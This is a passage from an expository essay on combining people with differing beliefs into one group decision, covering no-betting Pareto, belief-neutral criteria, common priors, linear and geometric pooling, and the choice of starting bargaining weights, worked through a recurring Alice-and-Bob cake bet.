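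People may agree to a trade because their tastes differ or because their beliefs differ, but only beliefs can be wrong. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) illustrates this with two mathematically equivalent trades. In the first, two people each have an apple and a banana. One values an apple as much as two bananas, and the other values a banana as much as two apples, so the first swaps a banana for the second's apple and both are happier. In the second, two people each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One gives this a probability of 2/3 and the other gives it 1/3. A dollar if oil is expensive corresponds to the apple, and a dollar if oil is cheap corresponds to the banana. Both trades are Pareto improvements, but in the oil trade at least one person has the probability wrong.

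### Could one shared belief justify the deal?

Gilboa and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test. One plan *no-betting Pareto dominates* another if

- every member whom the change affects prefers it by their own beliefs, and
- there is at least one probability distribution under which all of those members would still prefer it if they all held it.

The members can still disagree, and the shared belief need not be one that any of them holds. Suppose the founder of a start-up thinks it has a 90% chance of making $10 million but doesn't want to risk $1 million of her own. An investor who puts the chance at only 30% provides the $1 million in return for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million, and she gets a share of any profit without risking her savings. The deal would suit both of them if they agreed that the chance was 30%, or that it was 90%, so it passes.

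The bet on the cake fails. If both gave red a probability *p*, Alice would value the bet at 30*p* and prefer it to the split only if *p* were above 2/3. Bob would value it at 30(1 − *p*) and prefer it only if *p* were below 1/3. No *p* satisfies both conditions. The duel fails too, because each man's chance of winning would have to be above 5/6.

The same is true of any pure bet over money, as long as the members start with amounts that don't depend on chance and none of them likes risk. Such members take a bet only if they expect to end up with more money. But a bet only moves money between members, so under a shared belief their expected amounts can't add up to more than they started with.

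The test is closely related to the earlier result that no fixed weights reproduce the bet. Gilboa and colleagues proved that a suitable shared belief exists if and only if, for every way of weighting the members, the new plan gives a higher weighted sum of utilities in at least one state. With weights of one half, the bet scores 15 whether the cake is red or green, and the split scores 20, so no shared belief can justify the bet. In general, if no shared belief justifies a plan, there are fixed weights with which a group would never strictly prefer it, whatever the group believed.

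Checking for a shared belief has the practical advantage of requiring only the members' utilities. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator who asks a pension fund and an investment bank to produce a single belief under which both would gain from their deal.

But allowing any shared belief creates a loophole. Suppose the bet includes a clause saying that if the cake turns out to be blue, a rich friend will give Alice and Bob a whole cake each. Both consider this impossible, so the clause makes no difference to them. But under a shared belief that gives blue a probability of 1/2, and red and green 1/4 each, the bet would be worth 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 to each of them, so it now passes. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say the list of possible states must be chosen carefully. They still prefer not to limit the shared belief to the range between the members' own beliefs, because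 if some of the members are wrong, all of them might be.

The split doesn't no-betting Pareto dominate the bet either, because Alice and Bob both prefer the bet given their own beliefs.

### Adding up utilities under every belief

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, go further and rank the split above such a bet. They start from a story about two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who argued about whether a pillow was filled with natural down. Stiglitz thought the probability was 90%, and Wilson thought it was 10%. They agreed that the loser would pay the winner $100 and that the winner would spend $50 replacing the pillow, which they had to cut open to find out. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, although together they were certain to lose $50.

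Under the *belief-neutral* criterion, one plan is better than another if its total expected utility is at least as high under every reasonable belief, and higher under at least one. Brunnermeier and colleagues normally count the members' own beliefs and all weighted averages of them as reasonable. For Alice and Bob, these are all probabilities of red from 10% to 90%. With equal weights, the split is better because, as in ex post aggregation, its total is 40 and the bet's is 30, whatever the probability of red.

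This ranking depends on the weights. If Alice's weight is 0.8, the split scores 20. The bet scores 30 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 22.2 if red is 90% likely but 7.8 if it is 10% likely, so the criterion no longer ranks the split against the bet.

Brunnermeier and colleagues also give a version that needs no weights. A plan is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative is better for one member and no worse for any other. If the probability of red is 90%, the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. A lottery that gives Alice the whole cake with probability 0.85 and otherwise splits it is worth 28.5 to her and 3 to him. Some lottery beats the bet in this way for any probability of red from 10% to 90%, so the bet is inefficient. No alternative beats the split under any of these beliefs.

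By Alice's beliefs, the bet raises her expected utility from 20 to 27 and lowers Bob's from 20 to 3, so she expects to gain 7 and expects him to lose 17. Bob believes the same with the roles reversed. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe this as a kind of externality, meaning a cost that one person's choice imposes on another, though one of the three objected to using the word so broadly. The harm is odd because Bob doesn't agree that the bet harms him. But if Alice values each unit of Bob's utility at more than 7/17, or about 41%, of a unit of her own, she will prefer splitting the cake to betting.

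Brunnermeier and colleagues intend their criterion for cases where a planner is sure that some members have distorted beliefs, for example because they are overconfident. They set aside disagreements that come from different priors, and they accept that the criterion is paternalistic. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) characterises which belief a planner who suspects such distortions would select.

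### The case for letting them bet

Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, asks whether society should stop two people from betting against each other if they know they are betting only because their beliefs differ, and the bet harms nobody else. Alice and Bob are risking only their own cake, understand the terms, and know each other's beliefs. If someone makes them split the cake, each loses 7 units of expected utility according to their own beliefs.

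A planner who overrules Alice and Bob has no neutral belief to appeal to. The bet looks bad for Bob if red is 90% likely, for Alice if it is 10% likely, and for both if it is 50% likely, but in each case the people for whom it looks bad don't believe that probability. The belief-neutral criterion doesn't require the planner to choose among these probabilities, but under each of them it protects people from a risk that they consider worth taking.

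It may also be hard to tell whether a deal depends on conflicting beliefs. Suppose Alice thinks red and green are equally likely but loves red cake. She values a whole red cake at 54 and half of one at 36, but a whole green cake at only 6 and half of one at 4. She would then value the bet at 0.5 × 54 = 27 and the split at 0.5 × 36 + 0.5 × 4 = 20, and would rank every other plan just as the original Alice does. If Bob shares her beliefs but loves green cake in the same way, their bet passes the no-betting test, yet nobody could distinguish them from the original pair by their choices.

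Pivato and Tchouante (2022) report in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that Duffie and the economist Yves Sprumont rejected proposals to weaken the ex ante Pareto principle partly because of problems with state-dependent utility. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest asking people why they want to bet, which would often work. But people who want approval for a bet have a reason to give whatever answer will secure it. Duffie lists the difficulty of telling such bets from hedging as a separate challenge for regulators.

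Forbidding the bet can also lead to a worse outcome by almost anyone's standards. Suppose that without an agreement, Alice and Bob will scramble for the cake and damage it, leaving the winner with a utility of 25 and the loser with nothing. If each is 90% sure of winning the scramble, each expects 22.5 from it and refuses an even split. Both would accept the bet on the colour, which each values at 27. The bet produces a total utility of 30 and the scramble only 25, so a planner who ignores their beliefs should still prefer the bet. The bet also passes the no-betting test, because if both considered the colour and the scramble to be even chances, each would expect 15 from the bet and 12.5 from the scramble. Critch's two countries could be in this position if each expects to win the arms race.

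Someone who still wants to restrict such bets has to decide how to treat combinations of trades. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* considers a regulator who does not prevent beneficial trade and follows three rules:

- Do not object to trades between people with identical beliefs.
- If you do not object to several unrelated trades of this kind, do not object to combining them.
- If you do not object to a combination of two unrelated trades, do not object to either of them alone.

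The only policy that satisfies all of this is to allow every trade.

The no-betting test breaks the rule about trades standing alone. Suppose Alice and Bob can also exchange favours worth 10 units of utility to each. If both thought red was 50% likely, the bet and the favours together would be worth 25 to each, which is better than a split without favours, so the package passes even though the bet alone fails. It seems reasonable to give up this rule, because the favours may be worth having even if the bet comes with them. But then people can get a bet approved by bundling it with something useful, and this applies to joint policies because they bundle many trades together.

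### What does a good forecast earn?

Even if Alice and Bob should be free to bet, the results of a joint policy can look arbitrary. If two countries commission a machine and one predicts the rainfall better, the machine will give that country's interests more weight from then on, though being good at predicting rain doesn't make anyone's interests more important.

This is right about what people deserve, but the weights don't measure that. A lottery winner has a claim to her prize, though she hasn't earned it either, because everyone who bought a ticket accepted the rules. In the same way, Alice has a claim to a red cake because Bob agreed to it in return for a claim to a green one.

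Mongin's argument is compatible with this reply. He separates the Pareto principle, which concerns what an observer should judge to be better, from the principle that a political decision is legitimate because it comes from the people. He thought spurious unanimity is probably a problem for the second principle too, but not one serious enough to call it into question.

If the members' claims depend on consent, however, the members must actually have consented. A designer who gives a machine shifting weights because the members *would* have agreed to them is only predicting their consent. Gilboa and colleagues find the case for restricting bets especially compelling when institutions manage other people's money, such as retirement savings. The same reasoning applies to a government that signs a joint policy, because it bets its citizens' interests on its own forecasts, which many of them may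 not share.

### Is the disagreement real?

The case for the bet is much weaker if Alice and Bob disagree only because each has seen something the other hasn't. Suppose both began 50% confident in red, and each then glimpsed inside the box, where a glimpse shows the right colour 90% of the time. Alice saw red and rose to 90%, while Bob saw green and fell to 10%. If they tell each other what they saw, the glimpses cancel and both return to 50%. The bet is then worth 15 to each, so they both prefer the split.

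In this example, Alice and Bob have a *common prior*, meaning that they started from the same probabilities and differ only because they have received different information. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if Bayesians have a common prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal.

To see why, suppose Alice and Bob share a prior, and it is common knowledge that Alice gives red 90% and Bob gives it 10%. Take the set of states consistent with this common knowledge. Alice's private information divides the set into pieces, and in each piece she gives red 90%, so the prior probability of red given the whole set must be 90%. Bob's information divides the same set into different pieces, and in each of them he gives red 10%, so the same prior probability must also be 10%, which is a contradiction.

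Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey applied similar reasoning to trade in 1982. If people with a common prior had no reason to trade before they received private information, they have none afterward, as long as their willingness to trade is common knowledge. Suppose Alice and Bob have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that both prefer the bet to the split. Averaging over the pieces as before gives some probability *r* of red at which 30*r* and 30(1 − *r*) are both above 20, which is impossible. The same calculation ruled out the bet under the no-betting test. The deals that pass the test are the ones that people with a common prior could knowingly make with each other.

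Private information can mislead an observer even when the members agree about the facts. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it and put it back without showing it to the other. Suppose one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. The observer asks each person whether the number of white balls drawn is odd or even, and both say it is probably odd. Each expects the other to have drawn a black ball, so each would say "odd" only after drawing a white one. Both therefore drew white balls, and the number is even. If they hear each other's answers, they can work this out too and will change their minds.

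People don't always learn as much from each other's probabilities as they would from each other's evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin and see only their own result. Both give "the coins match" a probability of 50%, and telling each other this figure won't change it. To find out whether the coins match, they have to show them to each other. If they are offered a choice between a cake each if the coins match and a 60% chance of a cake each, both will choose the 60% chance, even when the coins do match. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the general point that a unanimous preference based on agreed probabilities can contradict what everyone would prefer after pooling their private information.

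### Where do different priors come from?

Critch assumes that the agents' disagreement is common knowledge. By Aumann's theorem, perfect Bayesians can disagree in this way only if they have different priors. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* that people can rarely justify having different priors. His argument depends on a condition he called *pre-rationality*, which *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* explains as treating the facts about how you got your prior as evidence to update on.

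Suppose Alice's genes make her more optimistic than her brother. Siblings inherit such genes at random, regardless of their circumstances, so her attitude is no better a guide to the truth than his. Hanson thinks that once she knows this, she should stop letting the difference affect her beliefs. To keep her own prior, she would have to dispute its origins, for example by claiming that it came from a process that tracks the truth better than the one behind her brother's.

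Wei Dai, who wrote two posts about Hanson's paper, objected with the example of a robot whose programmer tosses a coin to decide whether it will believe that coins land heads two thirds or one third of the time. To be pre-rational, the robot would have to treat the programmer's toss as evidence about other coins, which seems implausible. Hanson replied that his condition has little to do with whether a creator was rational, and that the point is to consider what you can learn from how you came to exist.

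*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* shares Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with a robot that knows all this and keeps its prior, even though it breaks no law of probability. But it raises Dai's complaint that Hanson doesn't explain how such a robot should correct itself. The essay suggests that people who trace a disagreement to genetic chance might average their beliefs but not their values. If Alice and Bob did this, they would both end up at 50% and split the cake. A commenter saw no reason to think that an average of many people's priors would be better than one's own.

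Other economists see nothing irrational in having different priors. Brunnermeier and colleagues note that Stephen Morris collected arguments in 1995 for treating different priors like different attitudes to risk. Gilboa and colleagues cite the huge volume of trade in financial markets as evidence that differences in belief matter in practice, despite the agreement and no-trade theorems. This is good evidence that people disagree persistently, but many of the traders may be overconfident, so it doesn't show that their disagreement is justified.

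Sharing evidence before signing a joint policy may not settle this dispute. Suppose Alice starts with a 75% probability of red and Bob with 25%, and each gets a glimpse that is right 75% of the time. Alice sees red, which raises her probability to 90%, and Bob sees green, which lowers his to 10%. If they compare notes honestly, the glimpses cancel and they return to 75% and 25%. The bet is then worth 22.5 to each of them, so they still want it. If they had started at 60% and 40%, glimpses that were right 86% of the time would also have moved them to 90% and 10%. But comparing notes would then have reduced the bet's value to 18 for each of them, and they would have split the cake instead.

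## Can beliefs be pooled first and utilities weighted once and for all?

Alice and Bob could avoid shifting weights by first agreeing on one probability for a red cake, then weighting their utilities once and telling the machine to maximise the expected total. This is ex post aggregation, and it makes the group an ordinary Bayesian agent. With equal weights, the group splits the cake whatever probability it gives to red, but that probability matters when Alice and Bob face a gamble that they win or lose together. How they merge their probabilities determines whether the group keeps to its own plans.

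### Agreement about the odds

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, who gave the duel example, looked for a kind of unanimity that a group with its own beliefs could always respect. Under their *restricted Pareto* condition, the group must follow a unanimous preference between two acts if the members also agree on the probability of every event that affects what those acts yield. Alice and Bob both value an even split at 20 and a coin toss for the whole cake at 15, and they agree that the coin is fair, so the group must prefer the split. The group may still turn down the bet, because Alice and Bob disagree about the colour of the cake.

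The theorem assumes that beliefs are fine-grained, so that any event can be cut into parts of any smaller probability. Restricted Pareto then implies that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and that the group's probability for every event is a weighted average of the members' probabilities. Statisticians call this averaging *linear pooling*.

The result for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again, because acts that depend only on agreed probabilities work like lotteries. For beliefs, suppose every member gives some event a probability of 50%. Each member is then indifferent between a prize if the event happens and the same prize if it doesn't, so the group must be indifferent too, and must also give the event 50%. Now suppose two events, A and B, have the same probability for every member but not for the group. With fine-grained beliefs, there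 is an event whose probability, for the group and for each member, is halfway between the probability of A and the probability that B doesn't happen. Every member gives this new event exactly 50% and the group does not, which is impossible. So the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for it, and a similar argument shows that it must be a weighted average of them.

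A member's weight in the average of beliefs need not match their weight in the sum of utilities. A village council could rely mostly on its one meteorologist to forecast floods and still count damage to everybody's house equally.

Billot and Qu (2020), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, similarly separate beliefs from tastes, but with a different condition, which counts a unanimous preference only if the members would still share it after adopting each other's beliefs. The bet fails this test too, because with Alice's beliefs Bob would value his side at 3.

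Neither result says how large the weights should be. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, settles this by rescaling each member's utilities to run from 0 to 1, adding them up, and taking the plain average of everyone's beliefs. He proves that this is the only rule that meets six conditions. Four of them are fairly mild:

- a group of one has the preferences of its only member;
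- nobody can impose their beliefs on a group;
- the group's preferences depend continuously on those of its members;
- the rule treats all members alike.

A fifth condition lets the group ignore redundant acts, meaning those that every member regards as equivalent to some other act on the list.

Under the remaining condition, if a group is indifferent between two acts and a newcomer is not, the newcomer's preference breaks the tie, provided that any difference between the newcomer's beliefs and the group's is irrelevant to those acts. Brandl explains the proviso with two experts. One is 90% sure of a first state and cares only about the prize that a risky act yields there. The other is 90% sure of a second state and cares only about the different prize that the act yields there. Both therefore value the risky act at 0.9. They value a safe act at 0.9 and 0.8 respectively, so the first expert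 is indifferent and, without the proviso, the second expert's preference would decide in favor of the risky act. But if we average their beliefs and their utilities, the risky act is worth only 0.5 and the safe one 0.85.

### Before the news or after it

Linear pooling can give different results depending on whether people average their opinions before or after evidence arrives. Here the evidence is a report from the friend with poor eyesight, who is right 80% of the time. If Alice and Bob average their opinions before she speaks, the group gives red a probability of 50%, which Bayes' rule raises to 80% when she says "red". If they each update on her report first, their probabilities are 97% and 31%, which average only 64%.

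This difference can change what the group does. Suppose a baker offers Alice and Bob either half a cake each for certain, or a whole cake each if the one in the box is red. The half cakes have a total utility of 40, and the gamble has 60 if red and 0 if green, so the group should gamble if its probability for red is above 2/3. Before the friend speaks, the group plans to gamble if she says "red", since its probability for red will then be 80%. But if Alice and Bob average their opinions again after hearing her, that probability is only 64%, and the group takes the half cakes. A trader could charge the group a small fee for the right to gamble if she says "red", and another fee to cancel that right once she has said it.

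The simplest remedy is to average the beliefs only once. A machine that starts from the averaged prior of 50% and then applies Bayes' rule will never reverse its plans in this way, even if Alice and Bob also update and the average of their new beliefs differs from the machine's probability. This is easy to arrange for a joint policy, which the members write in advance anyway, but harder for a committee that meets every month and asks its members what they think now.

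Another remedy is to change the pooling weights. The friend's report had a probability of 0.74 for Alice and 0.26 for Bob. With these numbers as weights, the average of their updated opinions is

0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.80

which agrees with pooling first. In general, each member's pooling weight must be multiplied by the probability that member gave to the evidence, and the weights then rescaled. These are the same numbers as the current weights in a Pareto optimal joint policy. Here, though, they affect only the group's opinion about the colour. The utility weights stay equal, so the group still splits the cake.

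To set pooling weights of this kind, the group must remember how its members reached their current beliefs. Dietrich notes that if the weights depend only on what the members currently believe and want, linear pooling still conflicts with Bayes' rule unless one member gets all the weight. To choose between 64% and 80%, the group needs to know whether Alice and Bob started at 97% and 31% or reached those figures by updating on a report.

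### Does one good forecast make an expert?

The same formula appears in the philosophical debate about how people who disagree should form a joint opinion. Sarah Moss proposed that they choose the opinion whose expected accuracy, averaged across everyone involved, is highest. If they all share a standard measure of accuracy, this opinion is the average of their probabilities. Staffel (2014), in *Disagreement and Epistemic Utility-Based Compromise*, asked whether Moss's proposal could be defended even though averaging before updating can give a different result from updating before averaging.

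Staffel first considered letting people agree in advance whether to update or average first. In her example, two people will learn whether one claim is true and must then report a shared probability for another. One expects a more accurate result if they update first, and the other if they average first. Moss's rule narrowly favours averaging first. But once both have heard the news, applying the same rule again means averaging their new opinions, so they would abandon the order they chose. Staffel sees no good reason to forbid this, because they know at least as much as they did when they made the agreement.

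Shifting the weights removes the conflict, but Staffel argues that nothing about knowledge or evidence justifies the shifts. Suppose two weather forecasters have equally good records over several decades. If something happens that one thought 80% likely and the other 20% likely, the formula immediately gives the first forecaster's opinion four times the weight of the second's. But the event may have had little to do with the question they are trying to answer, and the forecaster who said 20% may have had better reasons. A referee of Staffel's paper suggested that such quick shifts might be justifiable within very narrow areas of expertise.

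The formula would be right for a group that believed one of the forecasters had exactly the correct probabilities for everything, but didn't know which one. The imaginary decision-maker in Critch's coin example is in this situation, but hardly anyone thinks of experts this way. Staffel's objection therefore seems strong against weights meant to measure expertise. It has much less force against the utility weights in a joint policy, which record the terms of a bargain, and Staffel herself accepts that people might adopt shifting weights for practical reasons.

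### Multiplying probabilities

A group can avoid the problem of order with fixed weights if it multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. In *geometric pooling*, the group's probability for a state *s* is

p₀(s) ∝ p₁(s)^b₁ × p₂(s)^b₂ × … × pₙ(s)^bₙ

where the weights bᵢ sum to one and the results are rescaled to sum to one over all the states. For Alice and Bob with equal weights, red gets √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 and so does green, which gives 50% each. After the friend says "red", the two products are √(0.973 × 0.308) = 0.547 and √(0.027 × 0.692) = 0.137. The group's probability for red is therefore 80%, just as if it had pooled first.

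This works because Alice and Bob both multiply their probability for each state by the same number *L*, the chance of the report in that state. The pool therefore contains an extra factor of *L* to the power b₁ times *L* to the power b₂. The weights sum to one, so this product equals *L*, the factor by which the group would have multiplied its own probability.

Statisticians call a pooling rule *externally Bayesian* if it gives the same result whether people update on such evidence before or after pooling. Albert Madansky studied the property in 1964, and Christian Genest and others later investigated which rules have it. Geometric pooling is not the only sensible rule that does, so Dietrich uses a slightly different condition, in which the evidence is part of the description of a state and learning it rules out some states. He considers the group's whole preference ranking as well as its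 beliefs.

His theorem concerns rules that turn any list of members' expected-utility preferences into expected-utility preferences for the group. There must be at least one state that every member considers possible. He imposes three conditions:

- When all members learn something, the group's new preferences are its old ones updated by Bayes' rule.
- If all members have the same beliefs about everything and are indifferent between two acts, the group is indifferent as well.
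- Small changes in the members' preferences don't make the group's preferences jump.

If there are at least three states and the members' utilities don't change, these conditions hold exactly when the group adds up utilities with fixed weights and pools beliefs geometrically with fixed weights. The utility weights may be negative unless one strengthens the unanimity condition. If the members' utilities change, the weights may change with them, but they can't depend on anyone's beliefs.

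Learning changes the group's beliefs but not its utility function. Dietrich shows that a few steps of learning, some of them run backwards, can turn any set of members' beliefs into any other, so the group's utility function can't depend on what the members believe. When they all believe the same things, Harsanyi's theorem makes it a weighted sum of their utilities, so it is the same weighted sum when their beliefs differ.

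For beliefs, suppose the members learn that one of two states is true. Their new beliefs depend only on the ratio of their earlier probabilities for those two states, so the group's ratio can depend only on the members' ratios. With a third state, the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the third, both for each member and for the group. The rule that turns the members' ratios into the group's ratio must therefore turn products into products. The only continuous rules that do this raise each member's ratio to a fixed power and multiply the results. These powers are the weights, and they sum to one because the group has to adopt any belief that everyone shares.

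The theorem requires at least three states. If red and green are the only states, the members can't learn anything without learning which one is true, so linear pooling also passes the test. Once we include what the friend will say, there are four states, and linear pooling fails the test.

Dietrich illustrates the theorem with a variant of the duel in which only one of the gentlemen minds dying. Both want to fight, but the group refuses because its expected utility is about −0.75, whether it pools beliefs linearly or geometrically. Then both learn that neither has a superior weapon. By Bayes' rule, a group that had pooled linearly should now value the duel at 0.08 and accept it, but if it averages the gentlemen's updated beliefs, it values the duel at −0.19. With geometric pooling, the group values the duel at 0.01 whether it pools before or after updating.

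### The cost of multiplying

Under geometric pooling, if one agent is certain of something, the group becomes certain of it too. This is right when Alice alone opens the box and sees a green cake, but it also happens when she is certain by mistake. In the frozen-lake experiment, a geometric pool would have given failed moves zero probability, as the optimist did, so the robot could not have updated when a move failed. Shifting the weights avoided this by ending the optimist's influence.

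The result also depends on how finely the group divides the possible states. Suppose Alice and Bob both now think red is 50% likely, but Alice gives light green 40% and dark green 10%, while Bob gives them 10% and 40%. If they treat green as one state, geometric pooling gives red 50%. If they distinguish the shades, the geometric means are 0.5 for red and 0.2 for each shade of green, so the group's probability for red becomes 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56%. Linear pooling gives red 50% in both cases.

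So with geometric pooling the group may reject a probability that all its members agree on. Suppose the baker lets Alice and Bob choose between a bet that gives them each a cake if the one in the box is red and a 52% chance of a cake each. Both prefer the 52% chance, but the group that distinguishes the shades prefers the bet on red. This violates restricted Pareto, which Dietrich's theorem doesn't require the group to satisfy.

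Dietrich defends giving up that condition because conflicting beliefs can lead people to the same probability. Some people may think Brexit will harm the economy because government advisers said so and are usually right, while others may think so because the advisers denied it and are usually wrong. He also points out that people who notice new distinctions often revise their opinions about the old events too, so linear pooling isn't stable in practice either. This is a fair point about real people, but it doesn't apply to the example, where both members stayed at 50% after noticing the shades.

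He conjectures that no rule can satisfy both restricted Pareto and his condition on updating unless the group takes all its beliefs from one member. If he is right, a group that wants to re-pool its members' opinions after each piece of news would have to give up one of the two conditions.

### Leaving the group's belief open

Pivato and Tchouante object to both kinds of pooling because a single theorem is used to solve two problems. What the group should believe is a question about evidence, and how much each member's interests should count is an ethical question. Different ways of combining beliefs suit different situations, and a principle about fairness is not guaranteed to pick out the right one.

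Marcus Pivato's *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence* (2022) had already presented a principle that settles only the ethical question. Suppose the world unfolds as a random process, and the members disagree about the laws behind it but update by Bayes' rule as they watch. Pivato requires a planner to follow the members' shared preferences only if those preferences remain stable in the long run. He proves that, under this "eventual Pareto" principle, the planner must maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Apart from a weak compatibility condition, the principle doesn't link the planner's beliefs to theirs.

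The coin that is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time helps show why so weak a principle can be enough. Once Alice and Bob have seen enough tosses to agree about the coin, later tosses can serve as a lottery with known odds, which is enough for Harsanyi's argument. If they both want to bet now on which coin it is, the evidence will eventually turn one of them against the bet, so the planner is free to refuse it.

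Pivato and Tchouante obtain a similar result without waiting for evidence. Two people may disagree by ten degrees about tomorrow's noon temperature, but if their probabilities are spread smoothly, both will think it about 50% likely that the fifth decimal digit is even. They come closer to agreeing as the digit moves further along. Pivato and Tchouante apply unanimity only in the limit of such sequences of events, and again the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Their theorem also covers many members who don't maximise expected utility, including some who judge an act by its worst case.

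A planner of this kind can keep to its plans by choosing one prior and updating it. This suits a government that can get forecasts from a statistics office. Two people commissioning a machine would still have to agree on its prior, and both would care which prior they chose, because it determines whether they take the baker's gamble.

### Keeping a range of probabilities

The group could also keep a range of probabilities, as in Bewley's model, and rank two acts only when every probability in the range supports the ranking. If the group respects every unanimous preference, it can give all members weight only when their ranges overlap. Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon proved this in 2016. They also studied a weaker condition, under which the group must respect a unanimous preference only if the members rank all the relevant outcomes the same way. The baker's gamble meets this condition because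 Alice and Bob both want more cake, but their bet doesn't.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, explain that the weaker condition again makes the group's utility a weighted sum. It also requires every probability in the group's range to be a weighted average of probabilities from the members' ranges. If Alice thinks red is between 60% and 95% likely and Bob thinks it is between 5% and 65% likely, the group can use any range that lies between 5% and 95%. It can even settle on exactly 95%, which Bob rules out.

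Kurata and Nakamura think this gives the group too much freedom, because it ignores members who decline to judge. They consider adding a principle: if no member finds one act at least as good as another, the group shouldn't either. In its full form, this principle is too strong. Suppose two politicians both think that some event is between 20% and 80% likely. Under a reform, one would gain 30 units of utility if the event happens and lose 70 if it doesn't, and the other faces the reverse. For each of them, some probability in that range makes the reform better than the status quo. Neither therefore finds the status quo at least as good as the reform, so the principle says the group shouldn't either. But the reform lowers their total utility by 40 units whether or not the event happens, so a group that weighs them equally will prefer the status quo whatever it believes, which violates the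 principle.

A group that obeys this principle can give weight to the tastes of only one member, even if all members have the same range of probabilities. The only exception is for members who share a single precise belief.

The principle does much better when Kurata and Nakamura restrict it to cases where the members' tastes agree. For any combination of probabilities, one from each member's range, the group's range must then contain some weighted average of them. Alice and Bob both consider every probability from 60% to 65% plausible, so the group can't drop any of those.

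These theorems concern a single moment, but ranges also work fairly well when new evidence arrives. Suppose Alice and Bob are back at exactly 90% and 10%, and the group keeps every probability from 10% to 90%. When the friend says "red", updating each probability in the range gives 31% to 97%, which is also the range between Bob's and Alice's new opinions. Changing the pooling weights only moves the average to another point in the range, so the group gets the same range whether it pools or updates first.

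After the report, the baker's gamble is worth anything from 18 to 58, against 40 for the half cakes, so the group can't rank them. To choose, it needs an extra rule, such as taking a point between the best and worst cases. If it takes the midpoint, the plan to gamble after a report of "red" is worth 44 beforehand, and the group adopts it. After the report, the midpoint for the gamble is 38.4, below the 40 for the half cakes, so the group reverses its decision, as it does under linear pooling.

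### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Do utility weights stay fixed? | Does the group keep to its plans? | Shared preferences it may overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint policy with updated weights | No | Yes | None, judged at the start |
| Linear pooling, repeated after each piece of news (as with Brandl's rule) | Yes | Not always | Those that depend on disputed probabilities, such as the bet |
| Linear pooling once, then Bayes' rule | Yes | Yes | The same, judged at the start |
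| Geometric pooling (Dietrich) | Yes, while members' utilities stay the same | Yes | The same, and some that depend on agreed probabilities |
| A planner's own prior (Pivato) | Yes | Yes, if the planner updates by Bayes' rule | Those that would not survive further evidence |
| A range of probabilities (Kurata and Nakamura) | Yes | Depends on how it chooses between acts it can't rank | Those where members rank the relevant outcomes differently |

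Restricted Pareto alone doesn't guarantee that the utility weights stay fixed when beliefs are pooled linearly. As Dietrich points out, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's theorem concerns one fixed list of preferences, so the weights could be quite different for another list. The group has to decide separately to hold them constant.

### How large is the loss?

The table treats a group that overrules its members on a minor matter the same as one that overrules them on a vital one. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2026) provides a way to measure the difference. He relaxes unanimity so that when every member finds one option at least as good as another, the group may still prefer the second, but by no more than a fixed amount ε on its own utility scale. He proves that a group meets this condition exactly when its utility is within ε/2 of some weighted sum of the members'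 utilities. Harsanyi's theorem is the case where ε is zero.

The theorem also applies when each member's "utility" for an act is their own subjective expected utility, so we can use it to find out how far a group with pooled beliefs departs from its members' wishes. Let the group give red 50% and take the average of Alice's and Bob's utilities. Its scale then runs from 0 for no cake to 20 for an even split. Now compare two options:

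- the bet in reverse, in which Alice gets the cake if it is green and Bob gets it if it is red;
- a one-in-nine chance of the real bet, and otherwise no cake for anyone.

Alice and Bob each value both options at 3, so each is indifferent between them. The group values the reversed bet at 15 and the small chance of the real one at 1.7. The gap of 13.3 is the largest possible in this example and equals two thirds of the group's scale.

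If Alice and Bob were each only 51% sure of their own colour, the largest gap would be about 0.6, or 3% of the scale. The impossibility theorem applies to both cases, since it requires only that beliefs differ. But a group that pools beliefs and fixes its utility weights loses little when its members nearly agree about the facts.

It also loses little when the members nearly agree about what they want. Nascimento shows that if every member's utility for each outcome is within ε/2 of one particular member's, the weighted sum of the members' own expected utilities is within ε/2 of the expected utility of a Bayesian who has that member's tastes and a linear pool of everyone's beliefs. Business partners who all want the firm to make money could therefore average their forecasts and rarely choose an option that is much worse by the weighted sum of their own expected utilities. This result doesn't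 help Alice and Bob, because each wants the whole cake.

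## Which bargaining rule should set the starting weights?

Even if Alice and Bob pooled their forecasts, each would still want the whole cake, so they would have to decide how much weight to give each of them. Pareto optimality determines how the weights change as evidence arrives, but not where they start. Even a policy of always giving Alice the cake is Pareto optimal. Bargaining theorists have proposed several rules for choosing one Pareto optimal outcome, and each rule implies a pair of starting weights.

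### What the weights leave open

The five corner policies found earlier are the points (30, 0), (29, 18), (27, 27), (18, 29) and (0, 30), with Alice's expected utility first. The other Pareto optimal policies lie on the four straight edges between them.

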